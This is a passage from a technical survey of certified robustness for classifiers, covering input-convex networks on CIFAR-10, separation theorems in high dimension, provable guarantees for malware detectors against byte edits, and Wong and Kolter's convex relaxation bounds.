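$$a_i(z) = (x_i - p_i) \cdot (z - p_i), \qquad g(z) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(a_i(z)) - \varepsilon$$

Each aᵢ is positive at xᵢ and at most zero on the hull. If ε is positive but smaller than every aᵢ(xᵢ), the score is negative at every class 2 point and positive at every class 1 point. The network has one hidden layer with one unit per class 1 point, and every weight after that layer is +1, so the network is convex.

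### Can a blend of dogs make a cat?

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. For every picture x, Pfrommer and colleagues searched for the closest blend of all 5,000 pictures y⁽ʲ⁾ from the other class:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| x - \sum_{j=1}^{5000} \alpha_j\, y^{(j)} \Big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } \alpha_j \ge 0,\ \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

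A reconstruction error of zero would mean that x lies inside the other class's convex hull. No reconstruction had an ℓ1 error below 52. For one cat that the paper describes as typical, the errors were 294.57 in ℓ1, 6.65 in ℓ2 and 0.38 in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 error averages about 24 grey levels out of 255 per value, and the blend of dog images looks little like the cat.

The solver minimised the ℓ2 error, so another blend might have an ℓ1 error below 52, but the conclusion still holds. The solver's blend for each image has an ℓ1 error of at least 52 over 3,072 values, so its ℓ2 error is at least 52/√3072, or about 0.94. No other blend has a smaller ℓ2 error, so every cat is at least that far from the hull of the dogs, and every dog from the hull of the cats.

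Some convex network therefore fits all 10,000 training pictures perfectly, whichever animal is the sensitive class. The distance score has slope 1 outside the other class's hull, so it certifies each training picture of the sensitive class at its full distance from that hull, an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.94. These results apply to the pictures as stored. The cropped and mirrored copies usually added in training enlarge both hulls.

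### What training achieved

Pfrommer and colleagues then trained convex networks on the same pictures, with no feature map and no added copies.

| Certified class | Class 2 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Dogs | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Dogs | Cats | 77.2% | 63.9% |

With the threshold set so that test accuracy was equal on both classes, guessing would score 50%. The networks were far from a perfect fit, and the one that certified cats was only slightly better than guessing on new pictures. The choice of which class to certify mattered, even though a perfect fit exists for either choice. In a related experiment with added copies, certifying dogs again gave about 7% higher accuracy without the feature map, but the two choices performed about equally well with it.

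Pfrommer and colleagues leave it as an open problem to learn a convex ReLU network with 100% training accuracy on these pictures. No later paper appears to have reported one. The direct construction above would reach 100%, since each reconstruction already supplies the pᵢ it needs. But it would memorise one class picture by picture, using 5,000 hidden units and about 15 million first-layer weights. The harder question is whether ordinary training can find a perfect fit.

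It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from training. The existence theorem allows a network of any size, but the trained network had five convolutional layers with 16 channels each. Nobody has shown that a network of that shape can fit the data.

Poor starting weights are one possible cause. With the corrected starting weights of Hoedt and Klambauer, convex networks performed almost as well as unrestricted ones on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. That result is only weak evidence about separating cats from dogs with a single convex score. A ten-class network has a convex score for each class and chooses a class by the differences between scores, so its decision regions need not be convex.

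Siahkoohi (2026), in *A lift for input-convex neural net training*, studies how the non-negative weights can also get stuck near zero during training. The method Pfrommer and colleagues use resets any negative weight to zero, and random variation between training batches keeps pushing such weights back to zero after they leave it. The common alternative stores a free number u and uses log(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive, as the weight. When u is below about −2.94, the gradient reaching u is at most a twentieth of the weight's gradient, so the weight barely moves.

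Siahkoohi's remedy feeds the current training batch to a second network and adds its output to u, which can make a stuck weight fluctuate enough to start training again. On an image-reconstruction task, training with this remedy reached the same quality about three times sooner. The remedy made no difference where almost no weights got stuck. Siahkoohi also found that the log(1 + eᵘ) method did not train at all on the image task from Hoedt and Klambauer's starting weights, so the two remedies cannot simply be combined.

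Convex networks may also overfit more than some researchers expected. *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks* (Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Pfrommer and colleagues cite, reported that convex networks generalise better than ordinary ones. Hoedt and Klambauer did not see this benefit, and the drops of 16 and 13 percentage points from training to test accuracy in the table are also hard to reconcile with it.

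### Does high dimension explain the perfect fit?

Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the cats and dogs are separable because the pictures have so many dimensions. They support this with a theorem about random data. Take M points for class 1 and N for class 2, with every coordinate drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The labels carry no information. The probability P that the classes are convexly separable then satisfies

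$$P \ge 1 - \left(1 - \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\right)^d$$

in every dimension d, and P = 1 if d ≥ M + N.

The proof of the formula goes one coordinate at a time. If all the class 1 values in some coordinate are below all the class 2 values, then the slab between the smallest and largest class 2 values, which is convex, contains class 2 and excludes class 1. All (M + N)! orderings of the values are equally likely, and M!N! of them put class 1 first, so each coordinate provides such a slab with probability M!N!/(M + N)!. The d coordinates are independent.

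With five points per class and d = 784, the dimension of a handwritten digit image, the probability per coordinate is 1/252 and the bound is about 95.6%. With ten points per class, the bound drops to 0.4%. With 5,000 points per class and d = 3,072, the bound is about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁵, so the formula cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result.

The formula is also unnecessary for the five-point example, because d ≥ M + N there and the points are almost surely linearly independent. Some weight vector a then gives a·x = 1 for every class 1 point and a·y = −1 for every class 2 point, so a linear classifier separates the data without a curved boundary. When d is smaller than M + N, the formula never guarantees a probability above 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

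The bound is weak because its proof uses only slabs aligned with a single coordinate. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) use hyperplanes in any direction and get a far stronger result. In high dimension, two random points are nearly perpendicular as vectors from the centre. A random point x with 3,072 coordinates between −1 and 1 has a squared length of about 1,024, while its inner product with another random point averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 18. For x to be a weighted average of other points, at least one of them would need an inner product with x at least as large as x's squared length, which is some 55 standard deviations above the average.

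By Gorban and Tyukin's theorem, if 10,000 points are drawn uniformly from a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the probability that any of them cannot be separated from the rest is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Even in 100 dimensions, 2.7 million such points are all corners of their convex hull with probability above 99%.

The published bound for a cube guarantees nothing at CIFAR-10's size, though in the published simulations with 20,000 points, separation could be much more common than the bound implied. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sum of independent bounded numbers is to stray far from its average, gives a useful guarantee at this size. It shows that all 10,000 points have squared length above 512, except with probability below 10⁻⁷⁰. Applied to inner products, it shows that each of the 100 million ordered pairs violates the condition with probability at most e⁻²⁵⁶. The total probability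 of failure is still below 10⁻⁷⁰, so random data of this size are convexly separable in practice, whatever their labels.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, unlike those in random noise. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested how often new pictures fall inside the convex hull of a training set. After a random linear projection of CIFAR-10 to 10 coordinates, 89% of test pictures were inside the training hull, compared with 41% for 20 coordinates and 15% for 30. With raw pixels, the share became negligible long before the number of values reached the full 3,072.

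They also found that data points can each lie outside the convex hull of the others even when the data has few underlying factors. Points along a single curve do so if the curve bends through enough dimensions. The outcome depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

These results make the separation of cats and dogs unsurprising, but they do not prove it. Pfrommer and colleagues note that a finding about test pictures does not show whether every training picture lies outside the convex hull of other training pictures, so they needed their reconstruction test to check this.

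### A perfect fit can fail on new pictures

The same geometry shows why a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence of generalisation. Suppose a classifier's class 2 region is exactly the hull of the 5,000 training dogs. It labels every training picture correctly, but a new dog almost never falls inside the hull, so the classifier labels almost every new dog "cat". More training data would not help much. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball, the hull starts to capture new points only when the sample reaches about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly 10⁴⁵⁹ for d = 3,072.

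Larger convex sets can fit the training data equally well, and some of them may work on new pictures, but we cannot identify which from training accuracy. This limit of training accuracy is even clearer in the random-data theorem, where the labels carry no information, so no classifier could do better than chance on new points.

This problem also arises for non-convex networks. Balestriero and colleagues argue that successful image classifiers work outside the convex hull of their training data, so a classifier can still perform well there. For convex networks, it is not known whether some convex set contains most dogs and excludes most cats, including animals that nobody has photographed yet. The test accuracies of 57.3% and 63.9% are not encouraging, though a better-trained network might do better.

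### Certified radii on digits, shirts and pets

Pfrommer and colleagues compared certified radii on three image tasks: telling handwritten 3s from 8s (MNIST), shirts from T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST), and cats from dogs (CIFAR-10). For each task, they used the first 1,000 test images and thresholds that balanced the two classes. They restored the feature map for the cats and dogs.

The baselines included randomised smoothing with three kinds of noise, as well as a specialised method for each norm. The ℓ1 method was splitting noise, a deterministic relative of smoothing. The ℓ2 method was a Cayley network, whose layers have a controlled Lipschitz constant, and the ℓ∞ method was an ℓ∞-distance network, built from units that compute distances. The researchers also ran α,β-CROWN, a leading program for verifying ordinary networks.

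The convex classifier did best in the ℓ1 norm, where its radii were similar to or better than those of every rival on all three tasks. Only α,β-CROWN came close. The convex classifier's ℓ2 radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ℓ∞-distance networks had clearly larger radii on digits and clothing, although their ordinary accuracy on clothing was slightly lower. On cats and dogs, their accuracy never rose much above 50%, so the researchers left them out of that comparison. The convex classifier's ℓ∞ radii were comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN on every task.

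This ranking partly reflects how the researchers ran the rivals. Because α,β-CROWN's running time can grow exponentially with network size, they gave it a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units, trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, and a time limit of 30 seconds. A larger network or one trained for ℓ1 changes might have done better. For smoothing, they sampled 10,000 noisy copies and calculated the radius that 100,000 copies would have given at the same success rate, which favours smoothing. Unlike the rivals, the convex classifier can certify only one of the two classes.

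The convex classifier's speed advantage is larger. The table gives the average time to certify one picture in all three norms, except for α,β-CROWN, where it gives the time to check a single property.

| Method | 3s against 8s (seconds) | Cats against dogs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Convex classifier | 0.0016 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.09 | 9.13 |
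| Cayley network | 0.0005 | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 0.14 | not tested |

Only the Cayley network was faster, and only on the digits, where it was small.

Pfrommer and colleagues also trained a convex classifier for each of the 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits, with a shorter training run. Pairs with a 0 or a 1 tended to have the largest certified radii, while similar-looking pairs such as 4 and 9 had smaller ones. For most pairs, the median radius was about the same whichever digit was the sensitive class. The clearest exceptions were 1 with 9 and 4 with 8, and the researchers could not explain why one order was easier to certify than the other.

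## Malware: byte-level certificates and the edits attackers make

Pfrommer and colleagues motivate their convex classifier with spam and malware, but only one of their four data sets, Malimg, contains either. It holds malware files from 25 families, stored as greyscale images. Each byte of a file, a number from 0 to 255, becomes the brightness of one pixel, and the bytes run from left to right and wrap at a fixed width. The researchers padded or cropped every image to 512 × 512 pixels and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1, so the classifier takes 262,144 numbers as input.

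The network has the same design as the one for digits, but its passthrough connections feed the whole image to every layer, so it has about 66 million weights. All the methods compared were highly accurate on unaltered files. In the ℓ1 norm, the convex classifier's certified radii were about a hundred times those of the smoothing baselines, a much larger advantage than on the images of digits, shirts or pets.

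### What a radius means in bytes

Replacing one byte changes its pixel by at most 1, so replacing k bytes changes the picture by at most k in the ℓ1 norm. If a file has a certified ℓ1 radius of r, an attacker who replaces fewer than r bytes, at any positions and with any values, cannot make the classifier classify it as harmless.

The ℓ1 radius grows as the gradient's largest entry shrinks. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that this happens naturally with large images, because a classifier with more input pixels depends less on any one of them.

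An ℓ∞ radius below 1 guarantees nothing about replaced bytes, because a single replacement can change a pixel by as much as 1. Each replaced byte adds at most 1 to the squared ℓ2 length of the change, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers any set of fewer than R² replacements.

For Gaussian smoothing on Malimg, Pfrommer and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 14. If all 100,000 noisy copies of a file are classified the same way, the smoothing formula gives an ℓ2 radius of about 53, which covers roughly 2,800 replaced bytes. Their ℓ1 comparison counts the same certificate as a radius of 53. The convex classifier's hundredfold lead in ℓ1 radius therefore doesn't mean that its certificate covers a hundred times as many replaced bytes, and its advantage over Gaussian smoothing may be far smaller than the plot suggests.

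### Milliseconds against minutes

The difference in speed is not in doubt. The table gives the average time to certify one Malimg file.

| Method | Seconds per file |
|---|---|
| Convex classifier | 0.003 |
| Smoothing with Gaussian noise | 111.9 |
| Smoothing with uniform noise | 112.4 |
| Smoothing with Laplacian noise | 114.8 |
| Splitting noise | 994.5 |
| α,β-CROWN (one property, smaller network) | 6.1 |

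At these rates, certifying a million files would take the convex classifier about 50 minutes and Gaussian smoothing about three and a half years on the same hardware. The time for splitting noise grows in proportion to the noise level, which the researchers had set high to get larger radii. The seemingly moderate figure for α,β-CROWN covers only one radius in one norm. The researchers left out the Cayley and ℓ∞-distance networks because they would have taken too long on images of this size.

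### One malware family in place of clean files

The experiment contains no harmless software, because licensing generally prevents researchers from redistributing clean executables. Pfrommer and colleagues instead used the 2,949 files of the largest malware family, Allaple.A, as the clean class. For the malware class, which received the certificates, they drew an equal number of files at random from the other 24 families.

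This substitution probably makes the task easier. Files from a single family are likely to resemble one another much more than a spreadsheet program resembles a game, so they should fit more easily into the network's convex harmless region. The random split into training and test files is another weakness, because at least one family, Yuner.A, contains duplicated pictures, and copies of the same picture may be in both sets.

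The two-stage version, which also identifies the malware family, had an overall accuracy of 96.5%. Certified radii varied between families. Families with large radii in one norm tended to have large radii in the others, which suggests that they lie further from the stand-in clean files.

Pfrommer and colleagues call the byte guarantee primarily illustrative and don't expect it to have an immediate practical impact. Reordering unrelated instructions leaves a program's behaviour unchanged but can greatly change the picture, as measured in any ℓp norm. Inserting a byte can change it even more. If an attacker inserts one byte halfway through a file of 262,144 bytes, every later byte shifts by one pixel. If those bytes look random, as compressed or encrypted code does, neighbouring pixels differ by a third on average, and the ℓ1 change is about 44,000.

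### Does the size of an edit matter?

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the size of an edit is the wrong measure for malware. A doctored photograph must still look right to a person, but an altered program only has to work. Making an executable much larger is easy because off-the-shelf tools can add sections automatically. But removing a statically imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its developers may not have.

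Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) argue in *RS-Del* that the size of an edit is a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Many published attacks make a series of small local edits, each of which must keep the program working, so the number of edited bytes grows with the number of steps. Small edits also matter in practice. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules written in YARA, a pattern-matching format that malware analysts use widely, on a sample of executables. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could avoid most matches with an edit that small.

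The two arguments apply to different edits. A limit on the number of bytes changed is reasonable for an attacker who has to rewrite working code in place, but it is far too strict for one who pads the end of a file, where the thousandth byte is no harder to add than the first. Defending against padding requires a guarantee that holds however many bytes are added.

### Why additions cannot evade a monotone classifier

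A classifier is monotone if its suspicion score cannot fall when features are added or increased. Let P be a malware file that the classifier detects, let P′ be the file after the attacker has added material, and let φ compute the features. If the additions lower no feature, then

$$\varphi(P') \ge \varphi(P) \quad \text{in every coordinate, so}$$

$$g(\varphi(P')) \ge g(\varphi(P)) > 0$$

and the classifier still detects the file. The proof puts no limit on how much the attacker adds.

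Fleshman and colleagues proposed one way to build a monotone classifier in *Non-negative networks against adversarial attacks* (2018). If no weight in a ReLU network is negative, raising an input cannot lower any unit's output, so it cannot lower the score. Íncer Romeo, Theodorides and colleagues used monotone classifiers for malware in the same year. Either restriction would have stopped the attack that added keywords to PDF files, because it lowered the linear classifier's score only through keywords with negative weights.

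An input-convex network is generally not monotone, because the weights on its inputs can be negative. If a designer makes those weights non-negative as well, the two properties can be combined. Write the attacker's change as a − b, where a holds the increases and b the decreases, both non-negative. With no feature map,

$$g(x + a - b) \ge g(x - b) \ge g(x) - s \cdot b \ge g(x) - \|s\|_*\,\|b\|$$

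The first step uses monotonicity and the second uses the tangent plane at x. The usual certified radius then limits only decreases in the features, while the attacker may increase them by any amount. Pfrommer and colleagues did not restrict their networks this way, so their experiments don't show how much the restriction would reduce accuracy.

A monotone classifier could be much less accurate, because it cannot treat the presence of any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. If a feature is common in benign software and rare in malware, the classifier must either ignore it or treat its absence as evidence of malware, and it can use its absence only if attackers cannot add the feature.

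The features also must not decrease when bytes are added to the file. Counts usually meet this requirement, but proportions do not. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a certain value, the proportion is 10%, and appending 1,000 bytes with other values lowers it to 5%. Gimenez and colleagues warn that EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs, contains histograms with this weakness.

### Forty features that are hard to lower

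Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features by hand, including the number of sections in the file, the number of statically imported functions, the total entropy of a section, and signs of tampering such as a missing signature. Their threat model is an attacker without the source code, who they assume can raise these features by any amount but not lower them.

The training set had 12,000 malware files and 12,000 harmless ones, and the test set had 55,000 malware files from 550 families and 4,611 harmless files. The robustness test ran eight published attacks on 200 malware files that each model had correctly detected, with 60 seconds per attack. The attacks could use only the model's output. In the table, AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for which guessing scores 50%, and "resisted" is the share of files that the model still detected after every attack.

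| Model | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

Only the two monotone models on the 40 features have a guarantee, and obtaining it lowered their AUC by 21 and 16 points compared with their unrestricted counterparts. On EMBER, the same models were slightly easier to evade than the unrestricted ones, because attackers can lower many EMBER features and the proof does not apply.

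The ordinary network on the 40 features also resisted every attack, with an AUC of 89.9% and no proof of robustness, so most of the measured robustness evidently came from the features. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest as a compromise, although attacks disguised 1.5% of its files. The tests don't show how much the proof adds. Eight black-box attacks are a poor substitute for an attacker who studies the detector and designs an attack against it, and zero successes in 200 files is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

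The proof depends on a judgement about what attackers can do. Packing compresses a program and hides part of its content from any analysis that does not run it. A packer might lower the visible number of imported functions without access to the source code, and the guarantee does not cover that edit. Gimenez and colleagues accept that someone has to update the list of features as attackers gain new abilities.

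They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of suitably processed features. The processed feature can be the robust detector's own output, 0 for harmless and 1 for malware, which permitted edits cannot lower once it is 1. Requiring monotonicity therefore rules out no robust detector in principle, but the theorem does not provide a way to find one.

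### Learning which edits attackers can make

Their second detector, ERDALT, is designed to learn the processed features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the first count by 1 and raises the second by 1, so neither the CreateFile count nor the full feature list is safe. Their sum, however, doesn't change. ERDALT puts a linear layer in front of a monotone network and trains the layer to find combinations like this one.

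For each known edit, the method records the change δ that it makes to the features. The training penalises the linear layer A whenever Aδ has a negative entry. If Aδ ≥ 0 for every possible edit, then a whole series of edits changes the layer's output by

$$A(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n) = A\delta_1 + A\delta_2 + \dots + A\delta_n \ge 0$$

and the monotone network above it cannot lower its score. The argument needs a finite list of possible changes, all known at training time. A proportion breaks this assumption, since the effect of one extra byte on it depends on the length of the file.

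Gimenez and colleagues say that ERDALT is only empirically robust. It learned from 1,033 adversarial examples, and an edit absent from them may still evade detection. Using EMBER features, ERDALT reached 93.0% AUC and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of files, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary network. With the monotone restriction but no linear layer, the figures fell to 87.4% and 71.5%. Adding adversarial training to ERDALT raised resistance to 100% but lowered AUC to 85.5%.

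A simpler method did better. It discarded every feature that any of the known attacks had lowered and trained a standard model on the rest. A random forest had an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack. Monotone boosted trees had an AUC of 86.7%, about ten points higher than with the 40 hand-picked features. These trees are provably robust to attacks that never lower the remaining features, but the examples are only evidence of which attacks meet that condition.

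### Certifying insertions by deleting bytes

Huang and colleagues also limit the attacker's edits, but they measure them by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. Inserting a byte in the middle of a file counts as one edit, even though it shifts every byte after it.

Randomised deletion adapts smoothing to edit distance. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, classifies what is left and takes a vote. Although the method only deletes bytes, its certificate also covers insertions and replacements.

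The reason is short. Suppose r edits separate the original file from the attacker's version. Delete bytes from both, using the same random choices for the bytes they share, and one choice for each replaced byte together with its replacement. With probability pʳ, every edited byte disappears. The two shortened files are then identical and get the same answer. The share of votes for "malware" can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share for the original file is μ and a majority decides, the answer is safe up to

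$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(\tfrac{3}{2} - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Huang and colleagues reach the same bound by comparing the longest byte sequences that the two files share. With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.9, the radius is 101 bytes. As with other smoothing methods, the certificate holds only with high probability.

The method was applied to MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw bytes, on two collections of Windows programs. Without smoothing, MalConv was 98.9% accurate on both.

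| Data | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
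| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |

The last column follows from the formula with μ = 1. The median file's radius is already at or very near this maximum, so a better base classifier could hardly enlarge it. That would require deleting more bytes or changing the threshold. On Sleipnir2, the classifier remained surprisingly accurate when given one byte in 200, and certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. On VTFeed, accuracy had already fallen 12 points at a median radius of 68 bytes.

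Lowering the threshold for labelling a file malware strengthens the guarantee for the sensitive class, as it does for the convex classifier. At 99.5% deletion on Sleipnir2, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy. By the formula, this corresponds to labelling a file malware when only about 5% of its shortened copies are classified as malware. The largest possible radius for a harmless file then falls to about 11 bytes, which matters little if nobody tries to make harmless files look like malware.

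These radii are small relative to the files, with a median of 0.06% of file length at 99.5% deletion. Smoothing also helped against larger edits, although it gives no guarantee there. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four of them went well beyond the certified distance. In four of the six cases, attackers succeeded least often against the smoothed detector. Against one attack with no previously known defence, the success rate fell by 20 percentage points.

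The certificate is also conservative in that it covers every file within the distance, including the many that would not run. Huang and colleagues can make it less conservative by using a disassembler to group bytes into instructions and counting each edited instruction once. They also mention guarantees for narrower threats, such as attacks confined to one contiguous patch of the file, but many published attacks edit more than one patch.

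### Smoothing a list of features

A more recent method applies smoothing to EMBER's 2,381 features instead of the bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) divide the features into groups of about 50. To make each noisy copy of a file's features, they set a random fifth of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to a tenth of the remaining features. A boosted-tree classifier labels 50 copies, and the file gets the majority label. They trained and tested the method on 26,452 malware files and a collection of harmless Windows programs.

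Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on clean files: the smoothed classifier scored 99.81% and the unsmoothed one 99.75%. The researchers then disguised malware with PyMetaEngine, a program that rewrites machine code while keeping its behaviour. The unsmoothed classifier still detected 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one 99.86%. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers also corrupted the features at random. With 40% of the groups affected, detection was 84.14% without smoothing and 99.60% with it.

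Random corruption is a poor substitute for an evasion attack, though, since it isn't designed to fool the classifier. In a parallel test on MalConv, corrupting 40% of the bytes pushed the unsmoothed network's answers the other way. It labelled nearly every file as malware, which is why it detected all the malware.

A more serious problem is that the certified radius can be wrong. Giri and colleagues compute an ℓ2 radius with the formula of Cohen and colleagues, σΦ⁻¹(p), which assumes independent Gaussian noise on every input. However, the noise Giri and colleagues use leaves most features unchanged in most copies. Suppose a base classifier labels a file "malware" whenever one particular feature is below 0.51, and that feature is 0.50 in the file being tested. About 96% of the noisy copies are labelled "malware". With 48 votes out of 50, the published procedure certifies a radius of more than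 0.2. But if the attacker raises the feature by 0.02, the share of "malware" votes drops to about 24% and the file is no longer classified as malware.

This is a counterexample to the formula, not an attack on the classifier that Giri and colleagues trained, which may well be more stable. But their claim that its answers are mathematically guaranteed is unproven. They also search for the noise level that gives the largest radius, which is a problem because each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier.

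Even a correct radius would be hard to interpret. EMBER mixes quantities such as byte frequencies, section details and imports, and one small edit to a file can change several of them at once. Giri and colleagues obtain a radius of 0.23 in a worked example. If a feature is an unscaled count, adding a single item changes it by 1, which is more than that radius.

### Which edits each guarantee covers

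For the convex classifier, appended bytes count the same as replaced bytes, as long as they only fill padding and do not change the picture's layout. For randomised deletion, moving a block of code takes at most twice as many byte edits as the block has bytes, since the attacker can delete it in one place and insert it in another. Swapping two three-byte instructions is therefore well within a radius of 137, but moving a whole function may not be.

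| Method | Byte changes | Appended content | Insertions | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex classifier, ℓ1 radius r | Fewer than r bytes | Fewer than r bytes, if they only fill padding | Only if the total pixel change stays below r | Only if the total pixel change stays below r |
| Monotone classifier with monotone features | Only if no feature falls | Any amount | Any amount | Any, if the features ignore order |
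| ERDALT | No proof for unknown edits | No proof for unknown edits | No proof for unknown edits | No proof for unknown edits |
| Randomised deletion, radius r | Up to r bytes | Up to r bytes | Up to r bytes | Blocks of up to r/2 bytes |
| Feature smoothing of Giri and colleagues | None proved | None proved | None proved | None proved |

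## Convex outer bounds on ordinary networks, and the detector they yield

The feature-convex classifier has a certificate because its designers restricted its weights before training, and it certifies only one class. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) leave the weights free and rely on a convex relaxation of the network's possible outputs. Their method certifies any class and also yields a detector.

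### The reachable outputs

Let f be a ReLU network with one score per class, and let the attacker change each input value by at most ε. The attacker can then reach the outputs

$$Z_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The answer is safe if the same class has the highest score at every point of this set. Checking this exactly is the NP-complete problem described in the first section, so Wong and Kolter check a larger convex set instead. If the worst point of that larger set is unsafe, the check is inconclusive, because the attacker may be unable to reach that point.

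### One ReLU becomes a triangle

Suppose the number ẑ entering a ReLU stays between ℓ and u for every input in the ball. If ℓ is at least zero, the unit simply passes ẑ on, and if u is at most zero, it always outputs zero. Neither case needs a relaxation. When ℓ is negative and u positive, the pairs (ẑ, z) of input and output lie on a bent line, and the smallest convex set containing them is the triangle

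$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u - \ell}$$

The last condition keeps z at or below the chord from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u).

When ẑ lies between −1 and 2, the chord is z ≤ ⅔(ẑ + 1) and the triangle has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). At ẑ = 0 the unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to ⅔. The gap is largest there and shrinks to zero at both bounds.

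### A linear program

Once triangles replace all the ReLUs, every condition on the hidden values is linear. The winning class's lead over each rival is also linear in the last layer's values, so minimising each lead is a separate linear program. If every minimum is positive, the input has a certificate.

Take a network with a single input, x = 0.5, and ε = 1.5, so that the attacker can choose any x from −1 to 2. Let the winning class lead its only rival by

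$$g(x) = 1.75 - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

The first unit has the bounds −1 and 2 from above, and the second has −3 and 3. The true minimum of g is 1.25, at x = 0.5. The linear program can raise the first unit's output to its chord while it keeps the second as low as possible, so it minimises

$$1.75 - \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1) + \max(0,\, 2x-1)$$

The minimum is 0.75, again at x = 0.5, where the program sets the first unit's output to 1 although the real unit gives 0.5. The minimum is positive, so the answer is certified.

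A cruder method tracks only the range of each unit. The first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at least 0, which gives 1.75 − 2 = −0.25 and no certificate. These interval bounds loosen quickly with depth. In a random network with four hidden layers, Wong and Kolter found that the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. The interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47, while the convex outer set matched the true range closely.

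Negative weights cause the slack, so the linear program described earlier for input-convex networks has no slack. In the example, the first unit has weight −1, so raising its value to the chord improves the program's objective.

### A valid bound from one backward pass

Solving a linear program for every input and every rival class is too slow, particularly during training. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, a companion maximisation problem. Any feasible point of the dual has a value no greater than the minimum of the original program, so they can pick one by a fixed rule and still get a valid lower bound on that minimum.

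In practice, the rule replaces each ReLU whose bounds span zero with a straight line that errs on the safe side. Work backwards from the output. If raising a unit's output would lower the lead, use its chord. If raising it would increase the lead, use the line z = αẑ for some α between 0 and 1, which never lies above the ReLU. After the last replacement, an affine function a·x + b lies below the lead everywhere in the ball, and its lowest value there is

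$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \|a\|_1$$

where x₀ is the centre of the ball. For a ball in another norm, the corresponding dual norm replaces the ℓ1 norm.

Wong and Kolter set α to the slope of the chord, u/(u − ℓ). In the example that is ½ for the second unit, so

$$g(x) \ge 1.75 - \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2x-1) = \tfrac{7}{12} + \tfrac{x}{3}$$

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.25. This bound is weaker than the linear program's 0.75 but still positive. Choosing α = ⅓ instead would cancel the slope and recover 0.75 exactly.

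A single backward pass is enough only if ℓ and u are already known. Every hidden unit has its own pair, and Wong and Kolter compute these pairs layer by layer with the same dual bound. This requires one extra pass for each input dimension and another for each hidden unit whose bounds span zero. Training a digit classifier took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter call the direct computation completely infeasible for ImageNet. A malware picture from the previous section has 262,144 pixels, so it would need at least that many passes.

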